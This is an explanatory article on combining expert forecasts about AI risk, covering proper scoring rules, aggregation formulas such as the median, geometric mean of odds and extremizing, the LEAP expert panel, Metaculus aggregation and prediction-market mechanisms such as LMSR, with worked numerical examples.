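# Aggregating expert judgements about AI risk with polls, prediction markets and live group forecasting

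## AI forecasts and how their accuracy is scored

Expert elicitation means asking people for probabilities in a structured way and combining their answers into one number, the aggregate. Analysts have used it in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. People working on AI governance are now adopting it, partly because regulators have begun to ask for risk estimates without explaining how to produce them. The EU AI Act's code of practice, for instance, calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, that the code does not define those methods.

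How much anyone can trust the resulting number depends a good deal on the question. Some questions are about an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) or a trial with human participants. "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on MMLU by 2025?" is an example from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and RAND staff checked. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. Anyone who answered in 2024 could look up the result within about a year.

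Other questions ask for a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. For example, a question might ask how likely a criminal is to complete a particular step of an attack with the help of an AI system that solves half the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. Jackson and colleagues describe work by Barrett and colleagues, who used human experts and language models playing experts to link scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, to estimates of attack risk. Such a forecast can be checked only if a system reaches the stated score and someone then finds out how often attackers succeed.

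Forecasters also answer questions about catastrophe, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Many of them will be dead by then even if AI causes no catastrophe, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Groups can answer any of these questions in several ways. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents is interpreted as a 60% probability. In a Delphi panel, members answer, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In live group forecasting, participants work at the same time to form a joint answer, while they see or hear one another.

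### Why ask people at all

An insurer can estimate the probability of a flood from the share of past years with a flood, called the base rate, and can test flood models against the same records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues note that these events have not occurred and that near misses are poorly documented, so modellers cannot show that a risk model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. Lesser harms are also hard to count. For example, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in an attack, even where other sources confirm that it did.

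Test results are plentiful by comparison, but they measure capability. Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it, a target with weak defences, and success at every step in between. A high Cybench score shows that a system can solve hacking exercises, but it doesn't show how many hospitals will lose their records next year. Someone has to estimate how capability translates into harm, and for now that is usually an expert relying on judgement. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way to make up for shortcomings in the design of evaluations.

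Older industries partly worked around this problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. The method works well when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do that with much confidence for a general-purpose AI system. Even a carefully decomposed AI risk model needs numbers for its individual steps, and many of those numbers again come from experts. Jackson and colleagues write that experts struggle to give informed judgements without evaluations or real incidents to start from.

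### Resolution and calibration

A forecast can be checked at its resolution, when the question gets its official answer. "Resolution" also refers to the rule that decides the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives examples in its *FutureEval spring results*. A question about the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 resolved at $4.103 a gallon, based on figures from the government's energy statistics site. Another, about where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, resolved as second or third, based on the ranking by NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency.

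AI questions rarely have a rule this clear. No agency certifies the arrival of "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, so a platform must pick concrete criteria. Sarma and colleagues argue that these criteria define a narrower milestone that is easier to reach, which probably makes market dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Two groups can therefore seem to disagree about the future only because they answered different questions.

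(Statisticians use "resolution" in a second sense, for the skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The instructions for language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) use it that way. On forecasting platforms the word refers to settling the question.)

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, three of which turn out wet, is perfectly calibrated over those days, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, compared stated probabilities of rain with how often it rained and noted that good calibration alone does not show how useful forecasts are. One must also know how often the forecaster gives each probability,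 and the most useful forecasts tend to lie near 0% or 100%. A measure of accuracy should therefore reward both calibration and giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The measure that now carries Brier's name does both. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

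$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Brier scores in older work may use a different scale. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale), while the actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale).

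Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He worried that a forecaster who studied the scoring system might do better than one who studied the weather. Some plausible scores have this flaw, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely and says so has an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Exaggerating the forecast to 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30.

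Squaring removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is smallest, at zero, when $p = q$. In the rain example, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for feigned certainty. A score is "strictly proper" if only an honest forecast minimises the expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

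The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70% scores $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the public tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

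For forecasts in the middle of the range the choice between the two seldom matters much. It matters a lot near the ends.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.001 | 3.507 | 0.030 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.908 | 0.001 |

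The worst possible Brier score is 1, so if an event happens, a forecaster who called it nearly impossible scores only slightly worse than one who called it unlikely. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a forecaster gave the event a probability of exactly zero.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Rare disasters show this clearly. Suppose one of 100 separate hazards occurs, and Ann gave each hazard a probability of 0.1% while Bob gave each 3%. Lower is better on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Ann does slightly better on the average Brier score, with 0.0100 to Bob's 0.0103, but Bob does better on the average logarithmic score, with 0.065 to Ann's 0.070. Ann understated the true frequency tenfold and Bob overstated it threefold. Which error is worse depends on what the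 forecasts are for, and people comparing forecasters on low-probability risks would do better to decide this before they see the results.

### Why averaging helps, and when it does not

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.387. The mean of their forecasts is 40%, which has a Brier score of 0.36. This is 0.027 better than the average individual score, and the difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, $(0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3$.

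The match is no coincidence. For any set of forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with mean $m$, and any outcome $y$,

$$(m-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-m)^2$$

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. This follows from writing each person's error as $(p_i - m) + (m - y)$, squaring it and averaging over the group. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Scott Page of the University of Michigan teaches this result as the "Diversity Prediction Theorem", in which crowd error equals average error minus diversity.

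Variance is never negative, so the mean forecast never has a worse Brier score than the members' average score, however skilled they are. But the mean can easily score worse than the best member. In the example, the person who said 60% scored 0.16, while the group's mean scored 0.36. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate either. If the same three forecasts were spread out to 0%, 40% and 80%, the variance would rise by 0.08 to 0.107, but the average squared error would also rise by 0.08, to 0.467, and the mean would still score 0.36. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the more diverse of two groups is sure to have the more accurate mean only if the members of both are equally far from the truth on average.

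Errors that everyone shares are a bigger problem, because averaging leaves them in place. Page's slides also give the expected squared error of a group's mean when each member's estimate is partly random:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{variance} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the amount by which forecasters miss the truth on average, and covariance measures how far their individual errors move together. Suppose forecasters estimate what share of a benchmark a new AI model will solve. They have all read the same out-of-date results, so their estimates average 20 percentage points too low (a bias of 0.2), with a variance of 0.04. One such forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.08. If their remaining errors are unrelated, averaging a hundred estimates reduces this to 0.0404, but adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 0.04, the square of the bias. If those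 errors have a covariance of 0.02, perhaps because the forecasters have been copying one another, averaging a hundred estimates reduces the expected squared error only to about 0.06.

### Whose forecasts should count

Adding more forecasters does not correct a mistake they all share, so it matters who is chosen, and people disagree about whom to choose for questions about AI. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A domain expert is someone chosen for their knowledge of the subject, with or without a forecasting record. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria for "superforecaster" vary between studies and that recent studies apply the label to the combined forecasts of a group of professionals. A claim that an AI system has reached "superforecaster level" may therefore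 refer to the accuracy of a combined forecast that no single member of the group could match.

The case for using generalist forecasters rests on their track records. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, the decision psychologist Pavel Atanasov describes a two-year tournament on geopolitical questions. He reports that some people are reliably better forecasters than others, and that about twenty questions were enough to make use of the difference. Poll forecasters who considered themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. Because this finding is about self-rated expertise, it is weaker evidence against people whose expertise others recognise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, goes further and says that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area.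 But it adds that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another, which weakens the case for giving AI questions to people who earned their records on elections and wars.

Specialists know things that are hard to learn from the news. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates of AI risk require deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity and an understanding of AI development, and that very few people have both. They accepted that good generalists could compete with specialists on some estimation tasks, but left open whether a generalist can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

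AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. The survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Its author suspects that unfamiliarity lowers concern. But low concern could just as plausibly cause unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it, and a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

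The most direct comparison of superforecasters and domain experts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from the two groups. The groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Yet they still disagreed substantially about the risk from AI after months of structured argument. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is "no empirical basis" for deciding how much weight each kind of expertise should get in forecasts of artificial general intelligence. When the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, the organisers plan to check whether the people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views on existential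 risk, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

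## Combining poll answers into one number

Suppose five forecasters put the probability that AI causes some particular catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The mean of their answers is 10.2% and the median is 1%. Another common formula, the geometric mean of odds, gives 0.94%, and a standard adjustment called extremizing can lower that to about 0.09%. An analyst could therefore publish an "expert view" anywhere in a hundredfold range from the same answers. If the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, a government that used the mean should be willing to pay up to $102 billion for a safeguard sure to prevent it, compared with about $0.9 billion if it used the lowest figure.

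Before applying the formula, whoever runs a prediction poll has to recruit forecasters, ask them questions, clean up the answers and decide how much weight to give each person.

### Recruiting, asking and cleaning

The Forecasting Research Institute has published an unusually full account of these steps for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 from policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US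 public also take part.

Roughly 7% of the about 4,000 people on the expanded invitation lists completed a survey, and referrals added some more participants. Those who took part differed from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees.

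The institute corrects for this with raking, a standard technique in opinion polling. Raking adjusts respondents' weights one characteristic at a time, over several rounds, until the weighted panel resembles a target population. LEAP's target is the original invitation list, and it weights by age, experience, gender, education, continent, field, lab employment and ties to effective altruism. After raking, the share of the panel with ties to effective altruism fell to 12% and the share from leading labs rose to 16%. The headline results hardly changed, which is some evidence that these traits didn't drive them. But raking can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. For example, if the lab employees who expect the fastest progress were too busy to reply, giving their colleagues more weight won't recover their views.

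Panelists receive five or six questions about once a month, with background data and a resolution rule for each. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, calculated with proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top places can tempt people to exaggerate. If only first place wins a prize, a contestant may have a better chance of winning by giving a more extreme forecast than they believe.

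Someone then has to clean the data. LEAP dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Smaller errors can matter just as much. Suppose the fifth forecaster in the example means 40% but types 0.4 into a box that expects a percentage. The mean drops from 10.2% to 2.3%, and the median from 1% to 0.4%. LEAP asks forecasters for written reasons, which give an analyst some chance of noticing such an error.

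### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

For forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ the mean is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the five forecasters understands the problem and nobody knows which one. There is then a one-in-five chance that the true probability is 40%, a one-in-five chance that it is 10%, and so on, which gives 10.2% overall. But the largest answer dominates the mean. The 40% answer accounts for 8 of the 10.2 percentage points, and the mean would still be 8% if the other four forecasters had all said zero.

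A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end before averaging. Without the highest and lowest answers, the example gives $(0.1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 3.7\%$. Trimming reduces the effect of typing errors and of people who aren't taking the question seriously. But in a panel of five, it also discards two-fifths of the opinions. On a question about catastrophe, the people who gave the extreme answers may be the ones who have thought hardest.

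The median is the middle answer when the forecasts are sorted, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. Making the outer answers more extreme doesn't change it. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have developed many cleverer methods, but that a simple median does quite well in a wide range of settings. *Metaculus and medians* reports a forecaster's complaint that, because the median resists extreme answers, someone who knows a topic well can't back a strong view with a larger stake and gets no more weight than someone who is making things up. In small panels with widely spread answers, the median can also jump. For example, if someone who said 0.01% drops out and the middle two remaining answers are 1% and 10%, the median rises from 1% to 5.5%.

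Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 100% when a question has several possible answers. Suppose three people divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. LEAP therefore reports means for these questions and medians for most others.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more explanation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The method multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability:

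$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

In the example $o$ is 0.00944, which gives $p = 0.94\%$. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) and converting back gives the same result. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 0.1% to 1%, which suits forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude. Another advantage is that if all five people learn something that triples their odds, the aggregate odds triple too.

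Taking the geometric mean of odds avoids an inconsistency that arises with probabilities. The geometric mean of the five probabilities that the event happens is 0.83%, and for the five probabilities that it *doesn't* happen it is 88.2%. These add up to 89%, so an analyst would get a different answer depending on which set of probabilities they combined. With odds, the two results always add up to 100% when converted back to probabilities.

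The table shows how each aggregate responds when one person at either end gives a more extreme answer.

| Formula | Original five answers | Highest answer becomes 80% | Lowest answer becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 18.2% | 10.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.94% | 1.3% | 0.37% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.09% | 0.16% | 0.02% |

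The geometric mean is most easily distorted by very low answers. Few people have a real sense of the difference between one in ten thousand and one in a million, yet a forecaster who moves from the first to the second cuts the aggregate by more than half. A single answer of zero makes the aggregate zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Analysts usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the choice of number matters, and it may never appear in the published summary. If the first forecaster says zero, replacing it with 0.1% gives an aggregate of 1.5%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.37%.

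I see no formula that is best in every respect when answers are this far apart. The median and the geometric mean are close here partly because the example's answers happen to be spaced almost evenly on a log scale.

### Weighting by track record

All the formulas so far give each forecaster an equal say. An analyst can relax this by giving person $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and averaging the log-odds accordingly:

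$$\ln o = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If the person who said 0.1% has the best record and their answer gets four times the weight of each of the others, the aggregate falls from 0.94% to 0.41%. Giving that extra weight to the person who said 40% instead raises the aggregate to 4.5%.

Metaculus used to publish a number of this kind, the Metaculus Prediction, which it described as weighting forecasts by past performance and then extremizing them to correct for systematic biases. It was slightly more accurate than the site's simpler community prediction. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the weighted version and 0.108 for the simple one. The discussion of *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions, and adds that the difference can be larger in some categories, including AI. Metaculus deprecated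 the weighted version in November 2024.

A more drastic approach is to keep a few excellent forecasters and ignore everyone else. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* uses Metaculus data to test whether this improves forecasts. The comparison is difficult because the site's crowd forecast gives more weight to recent answers. If the chosen forecasters last updated a month ago, the crowd may do better just because its information is fresher. A commenter added that the realistic choice may be between five very good people at $200 an hour and 200 strangers who will forecast for almost nothing, and said they had never seen good data on which is better value.

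Nobody has a track record on catastrophe questions, so an analyst who weights forecasters by accuracy has to judge them on questions that have resolved and assume that the skill carries over. LEAP's raking weights don't require this assumption, because they are meant to represent the people invited and don't depend on who has been right.

### Extremizing, and when it backfires

Extremizing moves an aggregate away from 50% to correct for information that forecasters don't share. The usual method raises the odds to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1:

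$$o_{\text{adjusted}} = o^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1.5$, odds of 0.00944 become 0.00092, and the aggregate drops from 0.94% to 0.09%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the reasoning with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the outset. Two experts forecast tomorrow's flip. Each has seen one earlier flip land heads, so each gives heads a probability of 2/3. If both saw the same flip, they have one piece of evidence between them, and the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right forecast is 3/4. Any kind of averaging gives 2/3 in both cases. The averaged odds of 2 to 1 (2/3) must be raised to a power $\gamma$ of about 1.58 to reach odds of 3 to 1 (3/4).

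So the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. Multiplying the two experts' odds together, which is the same as using a $\gamma$ of 2, would give 4 to 1, or 80%. That is too high even when they saw different flips, because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias. AI researchers who have read the same papers and benchmark results are probably more like the experts who saw the same flip.

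Overconfidence requires a correction in the other direction. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) derives an exact correction of $\gamma = 2/k$ for two forecasters who both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor $k$. The plain geometric mean is therefore already right if each forecaster doubles the proper log-odds. If each quadruples them, $\gamma$ should be 0.5, which moves the aggregate towards 50%.

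There is decent evidence that extremizing usually helps. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites 2014 work by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers a partial explanation. It models forecasters who hold different pieces of information, and proves that when some hold more than others, moving an average of their forecasts (taken on a scale similar to log-odds) slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. This still allows for many cases where the move makes the average worse.

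Extremizing can make forecasts of small probabilities worse, because the usual method pushes them away from 50%, which is often the wrong starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. Forecasters give rain tomorrow an average probability of 30%, so their evidence makes rain more likely than usual. If they hold different pieces of that evidence, the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. But the usual method, with a $\gamma$ of 1.5, would lower it to 22%.

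The remedy is to extremize away from the base rate. If $o_b$ is the odds at the base rate, a version of the adjustment in terms of odds is

$$o_{\text{adjusted}} = o_b\left(\frac{o}{o_b}\right)^{\gamma}$$

In the rain example, this raises the forecast to 36%. When the base rate is 50%, $o_b$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual method.

Suppose the five forecasters in the catastrophe example all started from a base rate of 0.1% before looking at any evidence specific to AI. Their geometric mean of 0.94% is well above that, so extremizing should raise it. With the same $\gamma$, it becomes 2.8%, about thirty times the 0.09% produced by extremizing away from 50%. There are no past AI catastrophes to supply a base rate, so different forecasters may well have started from different probabilities.

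Tournament results based on the Brier score don't settle this, because forecasts of 0.94% and 0.09% get almost the same score when the event doesn't happen. Extremizing a small risk estimate away from 50% makes a strong assumption about where forecasters began, so it seems safer to report the unadjusted number, at least alongside the adjusted one.

### Pooling forecasts of dates and quantities

The answer to many AI questions is a year or an amount. For these, LEAP usually asks each panelist for three numbers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone whose 25th percentile for a benchmark score is 60 thinks there is a 25% chance that the score will be 60 or lower. The institute's scoring rule for these answers is proper, like the Brier score. At the 25th percentile, it penalises a forecast that is too high three times as much per point as one that is too low.

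An analyst can combine such answers in two ways. Suppose Ann's percentiles for the arrival of some technology are 2029, 2030 and 2031, and Bob's are 2049, 2050 and 2051. Taking the median of each percentile across the two people gives 2039, 2040 and 2041, which looks like a confident forecast of 2040, a year that both of them think very unlikely. The other method is to pool their full probability distributions, giving each person half the weight. This preserves their disagreement, because the pooled distribution has one hump around 2030 and another around 2050, and those two years are its 25th and 75th percentiles.

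LEAP publishes both types of summary. Asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. In the pooled distribution the middle half of the probability runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is noticeably wider. Murphy and colleagues also split the variance of the pooled distribution into two parts:

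$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within forecasters} + \text{variance between their means}$$

For work hours, 53% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between experts. Someone who saw only the median of 18%, or only the 9% to 28% range, would miss much of that disagreement.

Pooling isn't automatically the more accurate method. Murphy and colleagues cite a result by Ranjan and Gneiting that such pooling turns well-calibrated forecasts into a poorly calibrated one. The extremes also involve some guesswork, because panelists give only three percentiles. LEAP has to fit a smooth curve through them, and the curve's shape determines how much probability lies far below the 25th percentile or far above the 75th. Those regions matter a great deal to anyone worried about very fast AI progress.

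Dates are harder to combine because the event may never happen. In the eighth LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then the year they would expect this agreement if it does happen. The median expert's probability was 80%. The median year was 2050, with 2039 and 2065 as the 25th and 75th percentiles.

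Someone who held exactly those views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, and would reach 50% only at some point between 2050 and 2065. The answer "2050" is therefore easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by that year. Metaculus date questions can instead have an open upper limit, which lets forecasters place some of their probability beyond the last date on the scale.

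### The Metaculus community prediction

LEAP surveys a fixed panel about once a month. The community prediction on Metaculus is a running aggregate, and anyone can join, revise their forecast or withdraw until a question closes. The site excludes bots by default. It also hides the aggregate for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones too much.

For a yes-or-no question the community prediction is a weighted median. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from oldest to newest. The weight of forecast number $n$ is then proportional to

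$$e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts carry about half of the total weight, so a dozen people who change their minds can move the aggregate a long way. This weighting is deliberate, since old forecasts may predate important news, but it also makes the result depend on the order in which people answer. If the five forecasters in the catastrophe example answer from lowest to highest, the weighted median is 10%, while the reverse order gives 0.1%, again a hundredfold difference. The effect would be much smaller in a large crowd with no pattern in who answers when.

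By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, so a forecast on a ten-year question would lapse after one year. Metaculus announced important changes to this feature in June 2025. Withdrawals can change the community prediction even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from the site's guide, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50%.

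The AGI dates that journalists and policymakers often quote from Metaculus can shift even when no forecaster has changed their mind. Suppose five people forecast 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2070, so their median is 2035. If the two with the latest dates let their forecasts lapse, the median moves to 2030. On a chart, this looks the same as if the group had brought its forecast forward by five years in response to new results. A shift in the community date could reflect new evidence, new forecasters or lapsed forecasts, and readers can't tell which from the headline number alone. It would help to check how many people had a standing forecast before and after the shift, and how those who stayed had changed their answers.

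A fixed panel makes that check easy. In its eighth survey, LEAP repeated a question from its first about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both surveys. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, changes in membership can't explain the rise. Some individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

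## Prediction markets and what their prices mean

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading, so nobody has to choose a formula for combining them or decide how much each forecaster counts, as the organiser of a poll must. The price depends on what traders are willing to pay, and those who feel sure of their forecasts can influence it more by buying more.

### Contracts and order books

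Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an AI system passes some test by December, and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside fees and interest, someone who thinks the chance is 70% should be willing to buy at any price below 70 cents, and someone who thinks it is 50% should be willing to sell at any price above 50 cents. If they trade at 60 cents, each expects to gain 10 cents.

Many markets match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell. If the highest offer to buy is 58 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 62 cents, no trade happens until someone accepts one of these offers or a better one. The next trade may be at 58 or 62 cents, depending on whether the seller or the buyer is in more of a hurry, so the last traded price can jump by four cents even though nobody has changed their mind.

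*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes how shares are created and redeemed on Polymarket, which settles its trades on a public blockchain. Anyone can swap one dollar (strictly, one unit of a digital currency pegged to the dollar) for a Yes share and a No share in the same question, or swap such a pair back for a dollar. If one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, Polymarket uses their combined dollar to create a new pair. These rules keep the sum of the two prices close to a dollar.

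An order book works badly when few people want to trade. Someone who knows a lot about an obscure benchmark may find nobody to trade with, in which case the price won't reflect what they know.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

An automated market maker solves this problem by always quoting a price. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known one, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that market scoring rules act as market makers when there are many traders and as ordinary scoring rules when there are few.

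Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the formula. If traders hold $q_i$ shares in each outcome $i$, the cost function is

$$C = b \ln \sum_i e^{q_i/b}$$

and the price of a share in outcome $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

A trader pays the difference between $C$ after the purchase and $C$ before it. The sponsor chooses $b$, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

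For a yes-or-no question with $b = 100$, both prices start at 50 cents and $C$ starts at $100 \ln 2 = 69.3$. To raise the price of Yes to 60 cents, a trader must buy $100 \ln(0.6/0.4) = 40.5$ Yes shares. This raises $C$ to 91.6, so the trader pays \$22.3, or about 55 cents per share. If the event happens, the shares pay \$40.5 and the trader makes \$18.2. Otherwise the trader loses the \$22.3.

These amounts are 100 times the change in the market's logarithmic score, so the trader maximizes their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe. Someone who believes 55% has an expected profit of about 50 cents if they stop at 55 cents. If they continue to 60 cents, they can expect to lose about a cent overall.

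The sponsor usually loses money, in effect paying for the forecast. Chen and Vaughan show that this loss is limited, because each trader effectively pays the previous trader's score and the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. With two outcomes and an opening price of 50 cents, the largest possible loss is $b \ln 2$, or about \$69 when $b = 100$, however many people trade. Opening a question about a rare disaster at 1 cent instead raises the largest possible loss to $100 \ln 100$, or about \$461.

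A randomised experiment suggests that a market maker helps. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a forasting tournament that assigned over 1,300 people to play-money markets using either an order book or an automated market maker (LMSR). Over 147 questions, the average Brier score was 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the LMSR, on the older 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The order book did worst early in a question's life and on questions with few traders. But the link with the number of traders was fairly weak, and people chose which questions to trade on, so thin trading may not have been the cause.

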